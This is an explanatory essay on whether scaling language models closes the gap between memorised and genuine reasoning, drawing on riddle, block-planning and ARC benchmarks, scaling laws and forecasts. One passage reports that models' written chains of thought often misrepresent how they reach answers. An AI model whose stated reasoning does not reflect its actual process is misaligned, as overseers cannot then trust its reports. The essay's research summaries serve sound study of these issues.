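# Whether more compute and data will close the gap between apparent and genuine reasoning in language models, and how to test it with today's hardware

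## What is the gap between apparent and genuine reasoning, and what might cause it?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. They solve many problems that seem to require reasoning, including some very hard ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts how an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, in May 2026. But part of the models' success comes from problems resembling their training text, and that part can disappear when someone changes the problem.

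Suppose a person asks a model whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop 100 metres away. Models favour walking, which is sensible. If the person instead wants to get their car cleaned at a car wash 100 metres away, they need to drive because the car has to be there. Yet six of the seven models in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) still favoured walking. In an example from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Gemini and DeepSeek made the same mistake when the car wash was 50 metres away, and gave numbered reasons for walking.

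One odd question proves little, so Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, built thirty pairs, each with a genuine riddle and an altered version. In one riddle, three doors lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that has not eaten in three years. The lion's door is safest, since the lion must have starved. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion has not eaten in three days, so the empty room is the obvious choice. Nine models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. In about nine out of ten errors on the altered riddles, the model applied a trick interpretation where a literal one would do. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the genuine ones (50.5%), which suggests that the altered riddles are fair and answerable.

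Fascendini and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle's words and asked for the rest, word for word. The two models that did best reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and to fail the altered version. Models would show this pattern if they recalled the original answer and gave it for the altered riddle, but not if they were just weak at riddles in general.

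The effect also appears in other test sets. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found that models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored almost perfectly on 25 classic puzzles but much worse on 149 altered versions. Newer models do much better on simple questions but are still not fully dependable. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get every repeat and close variant of a task right. Most of the remaining errors were in reading images.

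### How a language model produces an answer

The program first splits a text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer. Each of its layers lets every position in the text draw information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and then processes each position separately. What a layer computes depends on its parameters, which are numbers learned in training and fixed afterwards. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

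A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Each layer needs the output of the layer below it, so the number of layers limits how many computing steps can run in sequence within a pass. GPT-J, a small open model from 2021, has 28 layers and uses all of them in each pass, whether the input is an arithmetic puzzle or a greeting. Serial depth is the number of steps that must run in sequence before an answer appears.

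Models can get around this limit by writing. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) defines a chain of thought as text that represents intermediate steps towards a solution and comes before the final answer. The model can read what it has written, so later passes can build on earlier results, and serial depth grows with the length of the text. In 2022 researchers found that examples of written-out reasoning, or just a request to think step by step, improved answers to simple logic and arithmetic problems. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" to write such steps without being asked.

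Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes them in detail. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that each actual next token in a collection of web pages, books, papers and computer code becomes more probable. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a model that answers questions, using examples of good responses, pairs of better and worse ones, and often reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a checker or a judge scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. This works best when attempts are easy to check, as with code that can be run against tests. The quality of an essay is harder to score.

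### Two meanings of "genuine"

People who ask whether a model genuinely reasons may be asking about its behaviour (whether it keeps giving right answers on new problems) or its process (whether the steps inside the model actually support the answer). The 2024 essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, by eggsyntax, covers both by defining general reasoning as thinking carefully and precisely, step by step, and being able to apply that thinking in new situations.

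Eggsyntax also objected to setting the bar too high, since people are not fully general reasoners either. The rules of seven-dimensional tic-tac-toe fit in a sentence or two, but hardly anyone can play it in their head without long training or tools. People expect any intelligent being to solve problems close to human experience, but excuse their own failures on other problems. So a drop in performance on unfamiliar problems does not by itself show that a model lacks something people have. Giving people the same pairs, as Fascendini and colleagues did, helps to check whether it does.

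A model can give the right answer through unsound reasoning. *The Model Says Walk* varied the distance to a coffee shop and to a car wash, and measured how strongly each of seven models preferred walking to driving. That preference should weaken as the coffee shop gets farther away. Distance is irrelevant for the car wash, so a model that took the need for a car into account would show a flat line. Instead, all seven models produced a car-wash curve with the same S shape as the coffee-shop curve, only lower. GPT-OSS-120B's curve was low enough that it correctly answered "drive" at 100 metres, but it used the same kind of weighing that led the other six models to the wrong answer.

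A shortcut can look like logical reasoning. Chan and colleagues describe a mechanism that earlier researchers had found inside a language model. When the model completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a bottle to someone, the mechanism rules out the name that has appeared twice and writes the other one. The same rule would complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with C, which is a valid conclusion. But it would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which does not follow from the premises.

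A model's chain of thought is a poor guide to how it reaches its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought, and a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) reports far lower rates of unfaithful reasoning, at 2.17% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking. These findings are compatible, because the low rates count cases such as a model switching its argument between two logically equivalent geography questions, and that kind of count would probably miss a step that simply has little effect on the answer.

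For these reasons, most of the evidence on whether larger models reason better is about behaviour. Anyone can score a model's answers, even if its parameters are secret, whereas OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. Behaviour is also enough for some purposes, such as producing a proof that a computer can check. The reasoning process matters for problems nobody has tested yet. A model that weighs the distance against the errand may pass at 100 metres and fail on the next question, and that failure can't be predicted from a score at one distance.

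### Two ways to measure the gap

Both measures need a familiar test and a matched test that requires comparable reasoning but on which resemblance to training data helps little.

- Reasoning gap = accuracy on the familiar test − accuracy on the matched test
- Retained share = accuracy on the matched test ÷ accuracy on the familiar test

The gap in points and the retained share can disagree. For example, a hypothetical small model might score 60% on the familiar test and 50% on the matched one, while a large model scores 95% and 80%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 15, so the large model seems to lean more on familiarity. But the retained share has risen from 83% to 84%, which suggests that it leans on familiarity slightly less. The gap is the number of correct answers lost per hundred questions when the test changes, while the share is the fraction of the model's success that remains.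 Someone who only wants right answers might ignore both and note that errors on the matched test fell from 50% to 20%. A claim that scale widens or narrows the gap is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

Real models can differ much more than that. These are raw scores from Fascendini and colleagues, with both measures worked out from them:

| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Reasoning gap | Retained share |
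|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 points | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 points | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 points | 90% |

Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap line of models and Opus a large, expensive one. Here Opus, the stronger model, did worse on both measures and also had lower absolute accuracy on the altered riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Opus but kept 90% of its accuracy, and the models differ in far more than size, so these results don't show that size makes things worse. The prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and the researchers report that extended reasoning was off for all nine models, so the scores mostly reflect how models perform when they can write very little.

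Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "reasoning gap" in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, defining it as the percentage decrease in accuracy. They rewrote 2,060 competition mathematics problems as small programs that produce fresh versions with new values, and found decreases of 58% to 80%. The scoring was strict, because a model got credit for a problem only if it solved the original and all three new versions. A model with no memorised answers and an independent 80% chance of solving each version would get all four right only 41% of the time, so unreliability alone would produce a decrease of almost half.

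### What more compute buys

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. For a transformer a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model computes its output, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameter. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used nearly the same compute, with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the tokens. "More compute" can thus mean a bigger model, more text or both. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters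 for each token, N counts only those in use.

Scaling laws connect these quantities to loss, the average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. A common form is L ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove and researchers fit the other constants to smaller training runs. The law predicts that loss will fall smoothly as N and D grow, and by roughly how much, but not which tokens the model will get better at predicting. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on real inference, and a model goes from giving those tokens a probability of 50% to 90%. Average loss falls by about 0.0006, and memorising a few more names could reduce it by the same amount. Low loss also doesn't guarantee correct answers. Textbooks deliberately show mistakes, as Chan and colleagues point out, and a model that predicts textbooks well has to reproduce them. Post-training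 shifts the target towards correct answers, but the law for pretraining loss doesn't describe that new target.

### Three things called memory

Language models have two kinds of memory that can vary separately, and discussions of whether models need "more memory" mix them up. Parametric memory is what a model has stored in its parameters, such as capital cities, grammar and the text of old riddles. Working memory is what it can hold and use while solving one problem, mainly the text in its context and the attention values it caches for each token to avoid recomputing them. A chain of thought adds to working memory but doesn't change parametric memory.

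Memory chips hold both a model's parameters and its stored attention values. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and its stored attention values add about 4.7 megabytes for every token of context. A shortage of chips can keep a company from building or running a better model, and it makes existing models slower, more expensive or limited to shorter texts. It does not change what a model computes from a text that fits in memory, so it cannot explain why an existing model gets the car wash question wrong.

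More parametric memory does not necessarily narrow the reasoning gap. A model that has memorized more riddles has more stock answers to misapply, which is the pattern in the recitation test.

### Three explanations

According to the resource explanation, the gap closes with more parameters, computation or data of the present kind. Small models rely on surface patterns because they lack the capacity to learn the general rule, or they have learned the rule but make errors applying it. These errors accumulate over many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes fifteen steps without error in 46% of cases, compared with 86% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. If this explanation is right, a larger model of the same design, trained on more of the same kind of data, should improve faster on the matched test than on the familiar one, and its retained share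 should rise towards 100%.

If the architecture causes the gap, the gap will persist at any practical model size unless the design changes. The fixed number of layers in a forward pass may be one cause. Larger models would then keep improving on familiar problems while their scores on the matched test levelled off, and they would fail worst on problems where many steps depend on one another. A changed design should do better with the same compute. One candidate is the looped transformer, which applies the same layers several times, adding computation without adding parameters.

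Scale could close the gap in principle but too slowly to ever do so in practice. Suppose the retained share rises by one point with every tenfold increase in training compute. Going from 84% to 100% would then take sixteen such increases, or ten million billion times the compute. The dispute over whether resources or architecture cause the gap is therefore partly about how fast the retained share rises with compute.

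The exposure explanation is that the gap comes from what the model has learned from, and persists until the training data or rewards contain the missing kind of reasoning, however large the model. It predicts that a larger model trained on the same data will still fail on the same problems, and that a small model trained on the right examples will do better on exactly those problems. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University reported something similar in 2025. As the blogger Sean Goedecke summarises their experiment, a model's performance dropped when a problem needed slightly more steps than the training examples had, or when the prompt contained a meaningless extra token. A little further training repaired only the fault it addressed. Goedecke doubts that we can learn much about full-sized models from a toy one, partly because reasoning may depend on a command of language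 that the toy model lacks. The narrowness of the repair is also a problem for the exposure explanation. If each variation needs its own examples, a defender of the architecture explanation can reply that the model's design fails to generalise from its training data.

The explanations can all be partly true, and improvements in newer models do not show how much each one contributes. Zhao's group also gave an example of a model contradicting itself about whether the United States was founded in a leap year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* adds that GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the task. They may have solved it because they are larger, because they write longer chains of thought, or because their training covered more problems of that sort. Recent gains come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report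 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report. A newer model therefore differs in more than size, and its better score could be evidence for the effect of either greater resources or exposure to similar problems.

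## Who expects scaling to close the gap, and how have their predictions fared?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for extrapolating from compute in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He estimated that training compute and the efficiency of training algorithms had each grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and that GPT-4 (2023) used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw training compute as GPT-2 (2019). In those four years, models went from writing barely coherent sentences to doing well on school exams. Aschenbrenner expected "effective compute", which combines hardware and algorithms, to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

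Earlier pessimists had underestimated this trend. When researchers released MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of it. The researchers thought that making models bigger would be an impractical way to solve the rest and that the field would probably need new algorithms. By mid-2022 the best models solved half, and by 2024 they solved over 90%.

But Aschenbrenner didn't expect progress to come only from bigger training runs. He listed "unhobbling", which includes chain of thought, reinforcement learning from human feedback and tools, as a separate driver of progress. His graph of growing compute doesn't include it. He also warned that text was running out. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, an archive of much of the web, holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Aschenbrenner thought companies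 would find a way around the shortage, partly because people inside them seemed confident. So even if his forecast comes true, that won't show that more parameters and more web text are enough.

### What the sceptics think is missing

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, denied that such trends measure intelligence. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, from June 2024, he called language models an "interpolative memory". He argued that a model stores many solution templates, picks one that fits and fills in the new values. Chollet calls this skill and reserves the word "intelligence" for building a new solution from pieces when no stored template fits. On this view, a larger model stores more templates and so does better on most benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which models already scored about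 95%. Chollet and Aschenbrenner would therefore both expect benchmark scores to rise, so rising scores aren't evidence for one view over the other.

Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to a task that is truly new relative to its training data. But it is hard to tell which tasks are new in this sense. If nobody knows what a model's training covered, a defender of this view can attribute any success to a template that nobody noticed.

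Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made a similar argument about planning. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) described ordinary language models as approximate retrievers, unlikely to work out a plan reliably on their own. The group prefers to let a language model propose plans and have a separate program check them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has complained since 2012 that deep learning is missing mechanisms. He wrote that year that it lacked ways to represent causes, would struggle to acquire abstract ideas and had no obvious way to draw logical inferences. His post *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed* cites a review from Caltech and Stanford that catalogues reasoning failures, including those of reasoning models. Such a catalogue can show that failures are widespread, but not whether they are becoming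 rarer. The post also gives no score at which Marcus expects progress to stall, so later results can hardly refute it.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI, the AI news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses sights, sounds and words into an abstract description and predicts that description instead of the next word or pixel. A second system would act in the world and learn from the consequences. A robot running a version of this design has moved objects it had never seen before, but this does not show that the design reasons better than a language model built with the same compute. Transformer found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

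Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the scaling era and now thinks it is over. In Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He suspects that companies design their reinforcement learning with public tests in mind, so models practise what the tests measure. He also thinks models generalise far worse than people. He compares a model to a student who spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming and masters every known technique. That student, he thinks, will probably have a worse career than one who did well after 100 hours. Training aimed at public tests would fit the exposure explanation. Poor generalisation could come from the architecture or the training method, and Sutskever declined to describe the principle he thinks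 is missing.

More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have accepted that progress is fast but expect it to be uneven. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. One reason to expect this is that reinforcement learning works best when attempts are easy to check.

### A forecast from June 2024

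Most of these positions are too vague to score. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* is more useful because in June 2024 its author, eggsyntax, gave probabilities for specific outcomes, then revised them that November in *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024). Several of these forecasts concern ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed. A prize competition had set 85% as the winning score.

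| Outcome | June 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving at block-stacking and ARC as they scale | 75% | 100% |
| Language models alone reach 85% on ARC before hybrid systems do | 10% | 20% |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4), with Python and repeated calls, reaches 85% | 60% | 75% |
| The generation after that does so | 75% | 90% |
| The current architecture, with tools, improves enough to do original AI research | 65% | 80% |

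Eggsyntax's doubts in June rested on three kinds of evidence: block-stacking, scheduling and ARC. The scheduling evidence hardly lasted, because a commenter soon pointed out that the study had many errors. (Eggsyntax also considered the argument that the failures are only a matter of reliability.)

The block-stacking evidence was stronger. In Blocksworld, a model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. An obfuscated version keeps the rules but changes the words, so that one object may "feast" another. Having seen many block puzzles therefore helps little. Even the largest models scored close to zero on this version.

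OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024, less than three months after the essay. Within about a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had run it on their 600 plain and 600 obfuscated problems, each with three to five blocks. These are the scores for prompts without a worked example, with the reasoning gap and retained share worked out from them:

| Model | Plain | Obfuscated | Reasoning gap | Retained share |
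|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | 35.5 points | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | 61.8 points | 1% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 45.0 points | 54% |

GPT-4o has the smallest gap in percentage points only because it solved fewer of the plain problems. A better measure is the retained share, the fraction of its success on the plain problems that a model keeps on the obfuscated ones. o1-preview kept about half, and the ordinary models kept almost none. The obfuscated vocabulary had been public for two years and might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers also made a version that used random strings for words. o1-preview solved 37.3% of that version, a retained share of 38%.

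The new model still had obvious limits. It solved 23.6% of 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 moves. Given 100 impossible problems, it correctly labelled 27 as impossible but produced full, invalid plans for 54. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 of the original problems in about a quarter of a second each. But the obfuscated test is harsh. Eggsyntax had complained in June that its vocabulary conflicted with normal English usage, and that people would find the random strings nearly incomprehensible.

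Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 a "Large Reasoning Model", different in kind from the language models they had criticised. Eggsyntax considered this goalpost-moving, but the distinction matters for the question of scale. The researchers' best guess was that OpenAI had taken a modified GPT-4o and used reinforcement learning to steer its chain of thought. If so, the score on obfuscated problems rose from 0% to 52.8% without a larger underlying model. The first forecast in eggsyntax's table concerned improvement "as they scale", and eggsyntax raised it to 100% partly because of this result. Performance did improve, but it is much less clear that scale was the cause.

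The ARC evidence also changed, but less. On the public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, also scored 21%, so the new kind of training can't have been the only way to raise scores.

In December 2025, eggsyntax wrote that essentially all the sceptical evidence in the essay had stopped holding for the best models within four months. In a later page, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax sees no fundamental architectural limit that would stop language models from scaling to general intelligence. There, eggsyntax gives an 80% chance that they will do most cognitive tasks as well as most people, if progress continues as expected and data and compute don't run short. The page also reports that models could do scientific research in small invented domains, but unreliably.

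### The ARC scores

The ARC tests are the closest thing this dispute has to an ongoing test of each side's predictions, because a leading sceptic designed them and people find them easy. Each puzzle in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who took the private test scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 competition.

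In the June 2024 interview, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% that December, using an enormous amount of computation. Chollet had said he would want to know how a model achieved any such score, since one that had practised on millions of similar puzzles could still be relying on memory. The o3 preview had trained on only hundreds of the public puzzles.

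The foundation behind the prize has since released two harder tests, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, according to ARC Prize's blog. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grid format, and at least two members of the public solved each task. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players must explore, guess the goal, learn how the game works and plan a way to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the games, while the best models scored under 1% at launch.

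Reported ARC-AGI-3 scores come from two setups that measure different things. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, the developer's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Date | Test | Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
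| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – |
| August 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Opus score comes from ARC Prize's 2025 results, the Sol score from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

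GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one, with no new parameters or further training, only better access to its own earlier reasoning. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, compared with 35.2% in the standard one. So at least on these games, much of what looked like a limit on reasoning was a limit on working memory. The adapted setup is arguably closer to what people experience, since they can remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because that setup treats all companies' models alike. It also thinks a future general AI should be able to pass under those conditions.

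ARC Prize also counted moves. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep an advantage in move count even after models learned to win, so another sceptical prediction failed. The foundation now calls Astra a step change in capability and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

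Practice on similar games could explain these results. ARC Prize keeps the test games from the public, so a model can't have memorised their solutions, but it also publishes example games, and a company could train a model on thousands of imitations. Chollet has argued in a later talk, summarised in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, that apparent progress on weak spots comes from brittle fixes by human annotators. Such fixes might explain why a model has stopped failing one famous riddle, but they don't explain well how a model learns an unseen game in fewer moves than a person, unless skill at the genre carries over to new games. In that case, the model has learned something fairly general.

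### New proofs and rejected papers

Mathematics gives stronger evidence against mere recall, because some problems have no known solution to remember. The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved it in one shot in May 2026, as Quanta Magazine notes. GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, has helped solve other long-standing problems, as OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

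A model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written, though it can retrieve known lemmas and standard tricks, and its proof may combine these in a new order. But mathematicians work in much the same way, and in 2024 Chollet defined the harder kind of reasoning as building a new solution out of existing pieces. The strong sceptical claim, that language models can only reapply solutions they have already seen, is no longer tenable.

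The proofs don't show how dependable models are on ordinary problems. One valid proof among many failed attempts is valuable if someone can pick it out, but a person who asks for advice usually gets one answer and has no checker. An open problem also has no familiar counterpart, so nobody can calculate a retained share. Mowshowitz finds that one model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wanted.

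Open-ended research tests the other side of the divide that Kapoor and colleagues describe. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished AI papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one question per agent, with six days and $3,000 of model use each. The agents wrote papers, and the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed them as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers got overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

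The logs show why. Both agents proposed directions close to those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-made or synthetic datasets. They gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats to their existing findings instead of redesigning the experiments. Both stopped with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The team also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, with different software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways.

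This early evidence comes from two papers. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and the experiment came before GPT-6 Astra. The result counts against eggsyntax's last forecast for the models of that summer, though eggsyntax admitted that "original AI research" was too vague to score properly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam found a similar pattern in data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI systems completed much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from benchmarks had suggested. Naam notes that automatic grading favours clear-cut tasks, so benchmarks leave out much of the messiness of real jobs.

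### What the record says about scale

Models have improved much faster than most sceptics expected, but training data, reinforcement learning, the length of the chain of thought and access to tools changed between generations along with size. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In one of ARC Prize's trials, Astra could also run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and small software libraries for particular games. A graph of scores against release dates shows the combined effect of all these changes.

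Supporters of scaling can reply that most of these changes are ways to use compute, since reinforcement learning and long chains of thought both take a great deal of it. Aschenbrenner's forecast also included unhobbling from the start. Supporters can also point to a pattern eggsyntax describes, in which sceptics name a missing ability and the next generation of models usually has it. That pattern is useful to someone who only wants to forecast what models will do in two years, even if nobody knows its cause.

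Some sceptics have stronger replies than others. Kambhampati's group can fairly say that ordinary language models of any size never solved more than a few of the obfuscated puzzles, and that progress came with a new kind of training. Chollet can say something similar about ARC. In 2024 he told Patel that frozen models lacked a way to adapt to the task in front of them, and later systems do far more work on each problem before they answer. Neither reply supports the claim LeCun and Marcus would most need to defend, that transformers are incapable of such reasoning. Kapoor and colleagues have the best recent evidence, but it will soon be out of date, and they plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

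Sutskever predicted that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform what models can do. That has barely been tested, because none of these results comes from scaling up one training recipe a hundredfold with everything else unchanged.

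## How can altered problems reveal limits that larger models hide?

A larger model may score higher on a test because it reasons better, or because it has learned more of the rare patterns in the test. The score alone can't distinguish these causes, so researchers alter the problems and measure how much the score drops.

### Why larger models learn rarer patterns

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) begins with the usual scaling law, L ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Unlimited training text would remove the last term, but a small model's loss would still include A/N^α. A large enough model can reach a lower loss than that with a limited amount of text. If the law holds, the small model will never learn some of what the large one learns, however long it trains.

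To find out what the small model misses, they trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 prediction tasks, some common and some rare. Each task depends on several features. They proved that the best possible network with room for N features keeps the N features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature to that task

Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and a rare one 10%, and each has three features with importance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying importance by the task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09, while the rare task's best feature has only 0.06. A network with room for three features learns only those of the common task, and it needs room for a fourth before it learns anything about the rare one.

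Forgetting makes rare tasks even harder to learn. In a narrow network, common examples keep changing the parameters and erase what the network learned from a rare example before the next one arrives. A wide network has already learned the common tasks, so common examples barely change it and it retains what it learned from the rare one. The researchers withheld the rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then supplied all the missed examples at once. Narrow networks learned the task briefly and then forgot it, while wide networks got better at it each time.

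Huang and colleagues tested this in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters by adding two invented tasks to ordinary training text. In one task, a model had to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering of 100 tokens. Larger models learned the tasks from much rarer examples. They also did better on pairs held out of training, so they had learned more than a list of examples. The researchers add that showing a model more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than making the model bigger, which fits the exposure explanation.

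This mechanism could hide a limit. Suppose a small model and a large model both solve 95% of problems whose pattern they have learned and 20% of all others. If the small model has learned the patterns behind half of a test's problems and the large one has learned 90% of them, they score 57.5% and 87.5%, although they are equally bad at unfamiliar problems. On an altered test where neither model knows the patterns, both would score 20%, so the small model would keep 35% of its original score and the large one 23%.

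Huang and colleagues did not use altered problems, so we can't tell from their work whether real models behave like this. In Fascendini and colleagues' riddle experiment, models that could recite more riddles scored higher on the genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across nine models. But stronger models may simply be better at both reciting and answering riddles.

### How to alter a problem

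The simplest change is to replace names and numbers. GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024, does this with templates made from GSM8K's school maths problems. A model that relies on its memory of the original answer will get the new version wrong. But new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong answer may then come from either faulty logic or a calculation error.

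If a model answers an altered problem with the original problem's answer, it has probably recalled that answer, whereas a near miss looks more like an arithmetic slip. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that after the numbers in a problem were changed, models still gave the old answer in about 30% of cases when they did not write out new reasoning. When they did write it out, the rate often fell below 25% for the smaller models, and below 20% in most languages for the 32-billion-parameter model.

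On school maths, new names and numbers now make little difference to a good model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 percentage points on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Letting the model write and run Python code did not make it more robust, which suggests that arithmetic did not cause the errors, but the drop was too small for this to be strong evidence. GSM-Symbolic had also been public for well over a year, so the model may have trained on similar templates.

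A stronger alteration changes a rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?*, by Wu and colleagues (2024), introduced "counterfactual" tasks of this kind, including addition in base 9. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, because 7 + 2 already produces a carry. Someone who understands carrying can adapt, but someone who knows only the base-10 routine will answer 89. (The obfuscated block puzzles instead keep the rules and change the words.) However, a changed rule also adds work, since the solver has to remember it and suppress a habit. People would make more mistakes in base 9 too. A fair test therefore needs a few easy questions to check that the model understood the rule, and ideally some human scores for comparison.

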